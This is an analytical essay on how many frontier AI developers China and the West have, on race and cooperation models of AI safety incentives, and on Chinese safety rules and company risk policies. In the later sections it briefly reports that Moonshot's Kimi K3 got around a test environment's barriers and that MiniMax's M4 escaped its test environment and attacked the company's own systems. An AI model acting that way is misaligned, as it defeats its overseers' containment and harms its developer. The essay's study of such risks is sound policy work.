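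### Consolidation in the West

Western AI investment is more concentrated than Chinese AI investment. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI raised about $172 billion in the first quarter of 2026, or 67.3 percent of the world's AI venture funding, according to The Bamboo Works' *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*. All Chinese AI start-ups together raised about $16 billion, although this figure and the $172 billion come from different datasets. Anthropic's share offering in November raised about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). That is roughly three times what the four Chinese start-ups had raised in eight months.

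This concentration has not reduced the number of Western developers at the six-month cut-off. Meta and Amazon pay for their models from their other businesses, and the start-up Reflection released an open model in October to compete with Chinese developers. This kind of funding has limits, though. Meta's free cash flow fell 91 percent in the second quarter, to $784 million.

Western developers face price pressure too. Liu (2026) reports in *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* that in August OpenAI was cutting the price of one model by 80 percent and Anthropic dropped a planned increase. If Chinese prices stay low, they may push out a second-tier Western developer before they push out Alibaba or ByteDance. An analyst who forecasts consolidation only in China will overstate how far the two sides are converging.

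### Small firms closing

Thousands of closures among AI companies do not mean that there are fewer frontier developers, though they are often read that way. The 80,000 AI companies that ChinaTalk reports as dissolved or deregistered were mostly not developing models, so their number is almost no evidence about the prospects of Alibaba or Moonshot. The shake-out after the hundred-model war did remove model developers, but they were behind the frontier group. Caixin Global (2026) finds that the model start-ups have narrowed to five: DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot and StepFun. These five, with Alibaba and ByteDance, are the seven possible members of today's frontier group.

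If a forecaster claims the frontier is shrinking but names no developer that has left it, they have probably made this mistake. The opposite mistake is to assume a company will stay at the frontier because it is still in business or has just raised money, even though its models are falling behind.

### Three scenarios for 2028

The start-ups' prospects are linked because they all depend on the same investors, so it is better to estimate each developer's chances twice, once assuming funding stays available and once assuming it dries up. The percentages below are judgements of the chance that a developer comes within six months of the frontier during 2028.

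| Developer | Money stays available | Money dries up |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 90% | 80% |
| ByteDance | 90% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 85% | 70% |
| Moonshot | 65% | 30% |
| Zhipu | 65% | 30% |
| MiniMax | 55% | 20% |
| StepFun | 35% | 10% |
| Tencent or a newcomer | 50% | 30% |
| **Expected number** | **5.4** | **3.5** |

Alibaba and ByteDance score highest because they have other income, and DeepSeek comes next because it has cash. MiniMax is below Moonshot and Zhipu because of its thin margin. Treating the developers as independent within each world, and giving a 60 percent chance to money staying available, produces these odds:

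| Developers in 2028 | Money stays available | Money dries up | Overall | Signs to look for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many (six or more) | 46% | 4% | 30% | StepFun or Tencent releases a model that closes the gap; DeepSeek and Zhipu list successfully in Shanghai; private investors keep joining the cities in new rounds |
| A handful (four or five) | 47% | 45% | 46% | One or two start-ups stop training their own large models and build on someone else's, as 01.AI did; funding rounds become fewer and larger |
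| Two or three, or fewer | 7% | 51% | 24% | Developers cancel listings; start-ups raise money at lower valuations, mostly from their home cities; large companies buy start-ups; Alibaba cuts its spending |

The most likely outcome is a handful of developers (four or five), and its probability hardly depends on the estimated chance that money stays available. If DeepSeek's listing failed and the analyst cut that chance from 60 to 40 percent, the probability of a handful would stay at 46 percent. The probability of three or fewer would rise from 24 to 33 percent, and the probability of six or more would fall from 30 to 21 percent.

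Every Chinese company could also drop out of the group while staying in business, if the American leaders pulled more than six months ahead. An analyst can detect this by repeating the count with a twelve-month cut-off. If only the six-month count falls, the gap has widened but the developers are all still operating.

Zhipu's existing shareholders can sell their shares from January 2027, and DeepSeek may list within months of that date. By mid-2027 it should be clearer whether investors will pay for several Chinese developers or only for the best known.

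## Working out what extra developers do to safety incentives

Local state money probably accounts for one or two of the seven companies that are, or might be, in China's frontier group. To judge whether that matters for safety, an analyst has to work out how companies would behave differently with five developers in the race instead of seven. Three simple models cover the temptation to cut corners when a rival is close, the patience companies need to keep a common standard, and the chance that one company breaks it. Their percentages describe hypothetical races and aren't forecasts, but they show when the number of developers matters.

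### How a close rival makes the leader careless

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, or skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causes a disaster.

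A team gets 1 if it wins with a working AI, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 minus its enmity, which measures how much it minds losing. At enmity 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at enmity 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all teams know one another's capabilities. The leader wants to be as careful as it can without tempting the runner-up to overtake. Let *s* be the leader's safety level, *d* its lead in capability and *e* the enmity between teams.

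1. To overtake, the runner-up must cut its own safety level to just below *s* − *d*.
2. If it overtakes, its AI works with probability of about *s* − *d*, so overtaking is worth *s* − *d*.
3. If it holds back, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth *s* × (1 − *e*) to the runner-up.
4. Holding back is at least as good when *s* × (1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *d*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*.

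The leader's safety level is therefore its lead divided by enmity, up to 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and runs an 80 percent risk of disaster. With the same lead and enmity of 0.5, it chooses 0.4, and the risk is 60 percent.

The average risk depends on the average lead. If the capabilities of *n* teams are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, they divide that range into *n* + 1 gaps of equal average size, so the leader is on average 1/(*n* + 1) ahead of the second team. At enmity 1 the average risk is then 1 − 1/(*n* + 1), or 67 percent for two teams, 83 percent for five and 91 percent for ten. Armstrong and colleagues give the risk as 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)), where µ is the top of the capability range and *e* is enmity, which produces the same figures when µ and *e* are both 1.

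A team with no rival would choose complete safety. Adding a second team therefore raises the risk from zero to 67 percent, while going from five teams to ten adds only 8 percentage points.

Extra teams don't always raise the risk, and Armstrong and colleagues report two exceptions:

- If no team knows any capability, even its own, all of them choose complete safety as long as µ is at least *e* × *n*. With µ at 10 and enmity 1, the risk stays at zero for any number of teams up to ten.
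- If each team knows only its own capability and µ is high, extra teams lower the risk. With µ at 5 and enmity 0.5, their formula gives 3.0 percent for two teams and 1.3 percent for five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. With µ at 1, the same change raises the risk from 56 to 72 percent.

Public rankings put today's developers closer to full information, although each company still knows more about its unreleased models than its rivals do.

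### Developers far behind the leaders

In the full-information race, the leader considers only the runner-up. If the top two teams have capabilities of 0.7 and 0.6 and enmity is 1, the risk is 90 percent.

| New entrant | Leader's lead | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Five teams at 0.4 or lower | 0.10 | 90% |
| One team at 0.65 | 0.05 | 95% |
| One team at 0.95 | 0.25 | 75% |

The five weak entrants don't change the risk, while the strong one lowers it because it can take precautions and still win. Average risk rises with the number of teams only because each random newcomer might end up just behind the leader.

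Applying the 83 or 91 percent to an industry by counting every developer in it is a mistake, because the calculated risk would then fall when a laggard closed, even if the gap at the top had not changed. In December 2026 the best Chinese developers are about three months behind Anthropic, and OpenAI is less than six weeks behind. In the model, the leader's carelessness therefore depends on the gap between these two American companies. Subsidies for a fifth or sixth Chinese follower would change the leader's carelessness only if they lifted that company into the top two.

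That conclusion assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. If a follower's model can also do harm, the follower's own precautions matter, and there is some evidence that followers take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people played a race of at least five rounds. Each round, players chose either a safe step or a faster, unsafe one that increased the winner's chance of losing everything. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, refitted the data from 338 participants. Players chose the unsafe step more often when they were behind, and even more often if their opponent had just chosen it. Players in a short game have far less to lose than a company does, so the experiment is evidence for the direction of the effect but not its size.

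### How patient companies have to be

Companies compete repeatedly, so one that neglects safety today may lose profits later. Suppose *n* equal firms share a market worth 1 in each round, and all of them test their models before release. A firm that skips the tests releases first and takes the whole market for one round. The others then skip the tests too, and competition eliminates all profits from then on. Let δ be the value today of a dollar earned in the next round.

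1. A firm that keeps the standard earns 1/*n* in every round, which is worth (1/*n*)/(1 − δ) in total.
2. A firm that breaks it earns 1, once.
3. Keeping the standard pays when (1/*n*)/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

Two firms can sustain the standard if each values the next round at least 0.5 times as much as the current one. Five firms need a value of at least 0.8, and ten need at least 0.9. Economists use the same calculation to ask whether a price-fixing cartel will last.

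A start-up with a 30 percent chance of running out of money before the next round can't value that round at more than 0.7 times the current one. That is enough to sustain a standard among three equal firms, which requires at least 0.67, but not among four, which requires 0.75. Cash-poor companies are therefore worse partners than rich ones, however many there are. Local funds could make a start-up more patient by keeping it solvent, or less patient by demanding their money back if it misses a deadline, as redemption clauses in Chinese deals do.

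A round lasts as long as rivals need to notice a breach. If firms value next year's money at 0.8 of this year's, the time it takes to notice sets the largest group that can hold together:

| Time to notice a breach | Value of the next round | Largest group of equal firms |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.95 | 18 |
| 1 year | 0.80 | 5 |
| 2 years | 0.64 | 2 |

Reducing the time from a year to three months would do more for the standard than closing half the industry.

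The thresholds also depend on the punishment. If firms still earned half their normal profits after the standard collapsed, the threshold would be 0.67 for two firms, 0.89 for five and 0.95 for ten.

Real firms are unequal, so the number of firms can mislead. A firm's incentive to break the standard depends on how many times its usual income it could earn by doing so. If that multiple is *m*, the firm needs δ ≥ 1 − 1/*m* to keep the standard. A company with 5 percent of the market that could take all of it would need 0.95, the same as one of twenty equal firms. If it could only double its share, 0.5 would be enough. An industry of many small, stable firms may therefore keep a standard better than five firms that can overtake one another with a single release.

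The repeated game also assumes that the firms face a prisoner's dilemma in each round, as the provinces did when they protected their own carmakers. This assumption is doubtful if the disaster would also destroy the firm that cheats, and the essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* rejects the comparison in its title. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the risk of disaster is low, racing is the only stable outcome. At intermediate risk, both racing and restraint are stable. At high risk, racing regardless of the danger is no longer stable. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities, because a cheater can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

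*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which a firm that stops cannot start again. If firms see immediately when a rival stops, there is a point beyond which none of them continues, however many firms there are. A firm left alone would stop there, so the last two would both stop, and so on up to the whole group. This result fails when firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, because racing until disaster can then be stable even with two firms. It also fails when each firm strongly suspects that its rival will never stop. Better monitoring doesn't always help, because at middling levels of trust, quicker news can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

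### The chance that one company breaks ranks

A single careless developer can cause some harms, for example by publishing a model able to help someone build a weapon. The number of developers matters more for these harms, and followers count as much as leaders.

*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) describes a group of people who all want the common good, each of whom can take some action that affects everyone. If each acts on their own judgement, the action happens as soon as one person thinks it worthwhile. It therefore happens more often than it should, because whoever overrates it most decides for everyone.

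The arithmetic also applies to companies that act for profit. If *n* developers decide independently and each has a probability *p* of breaking a common rule, the chance that at least one breaks it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 0.1, that chance is 27 percent for three developers and 57 percent for eight.

Nobody knows the value of *p*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds only limited evidence on how well leading developers' voluntary safety measures work in the long term. The value of *p* may also depend on the size of the group. If two bitter rivals each have a 35 percent chance of breaking ranks, the chance that at least one does is 58 percent, slightly higher than the 57 percent for eight less hostile companies at 10 percent each.

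The formula overstates the risk when the same authority binds all the developers. Suppose a regulator's order holds 80 percent of the time, and the eight developers act freely in the other 20 percent. The chance of a breach falls from 57 to about 11 percent (0.2 × 57), well below the 27 percent for three unregulated developers. The eight would be as safe as the three if the order held a little more than half the time. However, if the regulator drops the rule, none of the developers are bound by it.

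Critics of the unilateralist's curse object that people acting alone have often done good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their remedy, a principle of conforming to the group. A developer can also act alone by warning the public about a danger that its rivals would prefer to keep quiet.

### Newer models of races with many developers

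*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models companies deciding how much of their compute to spend on making AI more capable as they race from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms human experts in every field. In the model, a company that speeds up gets all the benefit of arriving earlier but considers only its own share of the added danger.

Gan measures this pressure by the cut in danger that a company would demand in return for a month's delay. The figure is 5.0 percent with two companies, 8.3 percent with three and 10.6 percent with four. It would be 0.25 percent if all the companies had to follow one rule that maximized their joint profits. In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two companies, 75 percent with three, and 81 percent with four or five. A fifth company doesn't raise the risk because four already devote as much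 compute to research as the model allows.

These percentages depend on a 75 percent risk for three companies at full speed, which Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The direction of the results is more informative than the levels, but it also needs care because Gan first assumes that the industry's total danger at a given speed is the same however many companies there are. If each company adds a fixed danger of its own instead, companies can respond to newcomers by slowing down, though total risk still rises in every case from one company to five.

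The common rule reduces risk far more than having fewer companies does. With three companies, the rule lowers the risk from 75 to 6 percent, while removing one company lowers it only to 53 percent. If one company alone slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals slow down only partly and the risk falls to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction the rule achieves.

Gan also finds that the race would disappear if every company published all its findings immediately, since no one could get ahead. China's open-weight releases meet this condition only partly, because a company can release a model months after building it, and the parameters don't reveal all the research behind it.

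*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) assumes that the industry has a fixed pool of resources. In the model, when more firms share that pool, they put more of it into speed and less into safety. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing toward artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most mental tasks) even though they expect to lose from reaching it. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three authors work, that a firm would suffer from a rival's catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win.

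Giving each firm more resources always speeds up the race. It makes the outcome safer when there are fewer firms than the critical number and more dangerous when there are more. So it matters for local industrial policy whether a city's money creates a new developer or enlarges an existing one such as Zhipu. A fixed pool of resources describes China, where developers compete for scarce chips, better than it describes the United States.

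Other recent work shows that incentives can go wrong with only two competitors. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), two rivals deploy dangerous AI although each expects to be worse off on average. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, let two firms choose between releasing a model now and testing it first. A large reward for being first can push both to release too early, and this is more likely if their models tend to share flaws. Models from Chinese developers that build on one another's open-weight models probably do share flaws. Each firm may also wait too long, hoping to learn from the other's release.

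Only one recent source varies the number of players in an experiment, and its players were language models. Pham and colleagues ran 180 races with three, four or five players. GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe step 16 percent of the time with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. The figures for GPT-5.4-nano were 84, 87 and 84 percent. Neither model's rate rose steadily with group size. The results are weak evidence about real companies because the payoffs changed along with the group size and these small models may not have understood the game.

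### Arguments for and against having few developers

The formal argument for having few developers is that each has more resources, a larger stake in the industry's survival and fewer rivals to watch. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A few companies are also easier to bring together for talks.

Competition has benefits that these models leave out. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, reports that language models have kept improving while prices have fallen and the lead has changed hands repeatedly. If a few companies controlled very powerful AI, they could also gain political and economic power that voters and courts could not easily check. Anyone who argues for merging developers on safety grounds has to consider both that danger and the danger of a race.

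More developers can also mean more checking, since rivals employ people who know how to test a model and have a motive to expose one another. Adding companies makes a breach more likely but makes each breach less likely to go unnoticed. Suppose each company breaks a safety rule with probability 0.1, and each of the others has an independent 20 percent chance of noticing. Three companies produce 0.3 breaches on average, of which 64 percent (0.8²) go unnoticed, or 0.19. Eight produce 0.8 breaches, of which 21 percent (0.8⁷) go unnoticed, or 0.17. If the chance of noticing is only 10 percent, three companies produce 0.24 unnoticed breaches and eight produce 0.38. In this example, extra developers reduce unnoticed breaches only if each company is likely enough to notice what the others are doing.

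### What one or two developers change

The three models can now put a size on the Chinese developers that local money may have added.

| Equal developers | Average risk with full information, µ and enmity at 1 | Value the next round must have | Chance that one breaks ranks (10% each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 0.50 | 19% |
| 3 | 75% | 0.67 | 27% |
| 5 | 83% | 0.80 | 41% |
| 7 | 88% | 0.86 | 52% |
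| 10 | 91% | 0.90 | 65% |

Going from seven developers to five lowers the average risk by about 4 points, slightly lowers the patience requirement and cuts the chance of a breach by 11 points. The effect on breaches is the most important because it doesn't depend on the extra developers being near the top. But an order that binds all seven Chinese developers 80 percent of the time would cut the chance of a breach from 52 percent to about 10 percent. For China, Beijing's ability and willingness to enforce a rule matter much more than whether cities have paid for a sixth or seventh company.

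Crowding does affect Chinese companies' incentives in their own market. MiniMax and Moonshot have the same score, so neither has a lead it could give up for safety. In the race model, neither would take precautions, even if the other Chinese developers disappeared. The start-ups also depend on their next funding round, which makes them less patient than Alibaba or ByteDance.

For the West, the result depends on which companies the analyst counts. An agreement among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google needs a value of only 0.67 for the next round, but they can lose customers to developers outside it. Counting every developer within six months gives the West five to seven, the same range as China, so the figures in the table are the same for both. The West's concentration is an advantage only for rules that need to cover just the top three companies. Even with those rules, the small gap between Anthropic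 and OpenAI gives the leader little room to be careful.

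## Judging whether a domestic safety standard can hold

China can bind all its frontier developers with one rule, and since 2023 it has done so by requiring them to file their models with regulators, a process that includes a security assessment. But regulators use the assessment mainly to control what a model writes, and most of the Chinese rules on catastrophic risk are still voluntary. Catastrophic risk here means the risk that AI contributes to an event that kills dozens of people or does billions of dollars of damage, for example by helping someone build a weapon or by escaping its developer's control. California has had a binding law on this kind of risk since January 2026, but the companies it covers set most of their own precautions.

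### Four checks

An analyst can put the same four questions to any standard:

1. Who does it cover? The stage of development matters as well as the list of companies, because a rule about public release doesn't touch a model that a company uses only internally.
2. Who enforces it, and what can they do to a company that ignores it?
3. What does a company gain by breaking it?
4. Does the enforcer have a stake in the company?

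It also helps to separate standards on content, such as political speech, discrimination and false statements, from standards on catastrophic risk. Titles don't reliably show which is which, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and official documents use it for everything from censorship to biological weapons. An analyst who counts documents with "safety" in the title will probably overestimate how strictly China regulates dangerous capabilities.

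To answer the third question, suppose that skipping a month of tests lets a company release a model a month early, and that the new model raises the company's gross profit by 20 percent that month. Anthropic's gross profit was about $29 billion a year in the spring, so it would gain about $480 million. Zhipu's was about $420 million a year, so it would gain about $7 million.

| Company and penalty | Gain from breaking the rule | Cost if caught | Chance of being caught that would deter it |
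|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, maximum fine in California | $480 million | $1 million | none is high enough |
| Anthropic, maximum fine in the EU | $480 million | $1,350 million | 36% |
| Zhipu, one-month suspension by a Chinese regulator | $7 million | $35 million | 20% |

The EU figure is 3 percent of $45 billion in annual revenue. The Next Web reported the 3 percent limit when the European Commission gained the power to fine these companies in August 2026. The calculation leaves out lawsuits, lost customers and the damage from a disaster, so companies have more reason to comply than the table suggests. It still shows why the size of a penalty matters only in relation to the company's profits.

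### China's filing rule

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, issued the filing rule in August 2023 as part of its Interim Measures for generative AI. The rule applies to services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). Companies must show that their models uphold core socialist values, avoid discrimination, respect individual rights and are reasonably transparent and reliable. A recommended national standard of April 2025, GB/T 45654, gives companies detailed tests for 31 risks of this kind.

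The rule covers all seven possible frontier developers, because each offers its models to the Chinese public. The regulator can stop a launch by withholding approval, and a company can hardly run a popular service in secret. The number of developers makes little difference to the regulator's workload. If each filed four new models a year, that would be 28 assessments, compared with more than 6,000 records already in the registers.

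However, a model could pass all these tests and still be able to attack a power grid. In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the barriers of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. The 31 risks cover content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability, so a company can follow the standard without testing for such abilities.

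Regulators have had more success with rules when they can measure compliance. In 2022 they required recommendation algorithms to "actively transmit positive energy", which Singer and Sheehan consider too vague to enforce. But the same regulation led platforms to add a switch that turns off personalized recommendations, and it created a registration system that the regulator later adapted for generative AI.

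The regulator's May 2026 joint guidelines on AI agents may have the same weakness. Developers are to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, and users are to keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines name "operational loss of control" as a risk, so they come closer to addressing catastrophic risk than the filing rule. But telling developers to "improve" sets no level that a model has to reach before launch.

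### National plans for catastrophic risk

China's leaders have publicly addressed AI risks. Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that AI should always remain under human control. The national emergency plan of February 2025 puts AI security incidents on the same monitoring list as earthquakes and infectious diseases. An October 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law added language on monitoring and assessing AI risks.

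The most detailed official text is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee and the country's computer emergency team published in September 2024. It names biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons, and it does not rule out a future AI acquiring resources, copying itself and competing with humans for control. The September 2025 update added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of "preventing loss of control". It also states that people can misuse open-weight models. The framework is guidance, so no regulator can punish a company for ignoring it.

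Zhang and colleagues cite research describing a pattern in China of issuing non-binding guidance first and making it binding later. They want regulators to require both tests for catastrophic risk and safety frameworks, in which a developer commits to particular precautions once a model reaches a dangerous capability. They argue that these frameworks would fill in the first two phases of China's existing four-phase emergency planning, which runs from prevention to recovery.

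In July 2026 a research centre under the industry ministry began recruiting companies and experts to build a safety benchmark, as Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*. The benchmark will test content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. It covers 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as GB/T 45654, so it probably measures much the same things. It will also test whether a model's safeguards can be bypassed, which matters for dangerous uses too. But a model can reliably refuse to produce insults and still be able to explain how to break into a bank.

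The plan announced in November is broader. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) describes standards for the whole life of an AI system, partly in response to the risk of AI escaping human control. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba would probably have to follow them. Rules on development could cover the internal models that the filing rule misses. But the announcement included no text or timetable, so an analyst should treat it as a statement of intent. Once the text appears, a good test will be whether it names a capability that a model must not have at launch and an agency to check for it.

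The fourth check also raises a question here. The official who presented the plan spoke for the economic planning agency, which also plans investment in computing and helped set up the national venture fund. If that agency ends up enforcing the standards, the same officials will be responsible for both promoting the industry and restraining it.

Some state testing of dangerous abilities has begun. In November 2025 a government-affiliated research institute evaluated fifteen code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team and rated two of them high-risk. It measured, among other things, how often people without expertise could get complete attack code. The developers could release the models regardless of the results.

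### Promises by Chinese companies

In December 2024 seventeen companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, ByteDance and Baidu, signed safety commitments under a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to assess models before release, keep testing them afterward, and maintain processes for handling vulnerabilities. Five more companies signed an updated version in July 2025, which asks signatories to assess the misuse of AI in "frontier fields". Neither version sets a danger level at which a company must stop.

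At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies made a stricter pledge to set such levels and publish safety frameworks. When Zhang and colleagues wrote, eight of them had not published a framework, including all three Chinese signatories (MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI) and five companies from elsewhere. There was no penalty for breaking the pledge, so the third check gives the expected result.

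The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the nonprofit Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI released in July 2025, sets "yellow lines", which call for extra precautions as a model approaches them, and "red lines", which can lead a developer to restrict further development or release. One red line for biology is a model that lowers the barriers to acquiring and spreading harmful agents, and developers check for it with published question sets. The framework is a voluntary template for developers.

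Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company has kept such promises. Concordia AI found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results from risk evaluations. DigiTimes passed on a report, based on unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks. It also quotes Sarah Sun, who runs a Singapore nonprofit on AI governance. She thinks Western companies publish risk reports partly to help raise money, while Chinese companies stay discreet because Beijing watches for AI threats and bad news could hurt market confidence. If she is right, stricter official attention could leave the public with less information about Chinese models.

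### DeepSeek's risk policy

*DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (每日经济新闻, 2026) reports that on December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a summary of its policy on systemic AI risk, which it describes as an internal company framework. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The EU's code of practice covers nearly the same risks, plus radiological and nuclear weapons. *DeepSeek的AI安全红线政策，符合国内的监管要求吗？* (数码风物志, 2026), a machine-written article, reports that DeepSeek drew on version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework. If so, a voluntary template has influenced at least one leading developer.

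DeepSeek sorts each new model into a tier by comparing it with models that already exist, as Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) explains:

- L1 models are weaker than the strongest open-weight model in the relevant area. DeepSeek can release them after an ordinary safety assessment.
- L2 models match or beat the strongest open-weight model but not the best closed ones. Releasing their weights requires further risk analysis, precautions and the approval of a new ethics committee.
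- L3 models match or beat the best models of any kind. DeepSeek can publish their weights only if the remaining risk is well short of its red lines, and it must keep a written record of the reasons.

The comparison is separate for each kind of risk, so a low average can't hide one dangerous ability. Rankings can also change between general tests. According to 凤凰网, MiniMax's M4 scores 33 percent on a test of changes to large code projects, while the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 25 percent. On command-line tasks, M4 scores 56 percent and Kimi 68 percent. Measured only against Kimi, M4 would be L2 on the first test and L1 on the second.

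DeepSeek also tests open-weight candidates without the filters that protect its website, because people who download a model don't get those filters. This is an improvement on testing only the finished service.

The tiers have a weakness that grows with the number of developers. Suppose DeepSeek has a model that would score 50 in an area where the best open-weight model scores 47, which puts it in L2. If Moonshot then publishes a model that scores 55, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 without becoming any safer. The more companies publish weights, the higher the best open-weight score is likely to be, so the least cautious developer sets the standard for the rest. The argument for the tiers is that a model weaker than one anyone can already download adds little danger. This is reasonable for a single release, but it doesn't give a point at which the developers as a group would stop.

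The policy is weakest on enforcement. The committee can invite outside experts but doesn't have to. It has at least seven regular members, all from DeepSeek's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, so they may have to block their own employer's release. For the same reason, 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts that companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

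### MiniMax's restricted release

MiniMax gave a more concrete example of restraint on the same day. According to the software directory TrustList, it launched M4 as a paid service but held back the weights. It plans to release them after internal and third-party safety evaluations, which it hopes to finish within weeks. It also reduced some of the model's cybersecurity abilities in the public version and will offer the full abilities only to approved research institutions in China.

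In tests, MiniMax's M4 broke published encryption schemes that had no known breaks, found serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used code, and combined flaws to escape its test environment and attack the company's own systems. Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, reports that MiniMax strengthened its defences as a result. China's filing rule does not require a company to hold back a model for any of these abilities.

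The restraint is hard to interpret because MiniMax gave up little. It is the only seller of M4 until the weights are released, so withholding them serves its commercial interest as well as safety. A delay that lost customers to a rival would be stronger evidence. The cyber restrictions are better evidence because they remove something buyers would pay for, but they may not last once the weights are released and other people can retrain the model.

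Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have reportedly announced new restrictions too. The companies may have tightened at once, without a new law, because they copied one another, because officials quietly asked them to, or because they hope to head off regulation. In July, Shen (2026) reported in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that policy analysts thought a change in China's rules might be close. Ma writes for the Global Times, a state-run newspaper that presents the moves as proof of Chinese responsibility, so her account is more reliable on what the companies announced than on why.

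The US National Security Agency is reportedly considering restrictions on AI research into encryption. A government restriction would bind every company it covered, whereas MiniMax's decision leaves its rivals free to release the same ability. Castro (2026) objects in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that researchers have to find weaknesses before anyone can repair them.

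### Do city shareholdings weaken enforcement?

Some argue that local industrial policy undermines safety rules because the officials who first review a company's filings also answer to local leaders, and funds under those leaders may own shares in the company. Companies submit these filings to the cyberspace office of their province or provincial-level city, which reviews them before the national regulator does.

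The local government's financial interest can be large, as in the case of Zhipu. The company files in Beijing, where funds of the city and two of its districts held 5.3 percent of it before its listing. In June 2026, Pudong's 2.05 percent stake of the same kind was worth over HK$9.5 billion, so Beijing's holdings were worth about HK$24 billion. If a failed assessment delayed a Zhipu model and the share price fell by 10 percent, funds linked to the government that reviews the filing would lose about HK$2.4 billion on paper.

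The conflict is narrower than Zhipu's list of investors suggests. Five other cities invested in the company, but their offices don't review its filings. Beijing's funds supplied only 1.2 billion of the 3.9 billion yuan that Zhipu received from local funds. Among the other frontier developers, the same conflict could arise only at MiniMax, Moonshot and StepFun, because the rest grew without local funds.

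The local office's decision also isn't final, because the national regulator reviews the same filing and has no reason to protect Beijing's portfolio. State shareholding can even strengthen control. According to Singer and Sheehan, state entities took board seats at some technology companies during the 2020 to 2022 crackdown on the sector. The rewards that cities pay for filings also give small companies a reason to comply with the rule.

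There is no well-documented AI case in which a city's shareholding weakened enforcement. The closest episode suggests that the central government can impose restrictions despite local enthusiasm. In early 2026, many Chinese technology companies and local governments took up OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. The national computer emergency team warned that it could misread an instruction and delete emails or production data, and central regulators quickly restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies. But restricting the state's own organizations is much easier than refusing a launch to a private company with several cities among its shareholders.

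There may also be no known case because rejected filings don't appear in the public registers and because cities have few reasons to resist a content test, since mayors gain nothing from a chatbot that insults the Party. The conflict would become serious if a rule could delay a local champion by months. Provinces similarly protected the car companies they owned but not private ones.

Enforcement may have weakened if the local office approves companies with city shareholders faster than other companies in the same province, or if the national regulator often overturns that office's approvals. The clearest sign would be a city lobbying for an exemption after a rule delays its company. If reviews took 60 days on average for city-backed companies and 90 for others, an analyst would still need to check whether the city-backed companies were better funded and so prepared better applications.

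The central government has the same conflict on a larger scale. Zhang and colleagues cite a law-journal article arguing that the Chinese state is at once policymaker, investor, supplier, customer and regulator in AI, and that tensions between these roles shape its rules. The national AI fund, for example, owns part of DeepSeek. Even if cities stopped investing, the state would still have a stake in the industry it regulates.

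### The American state laws

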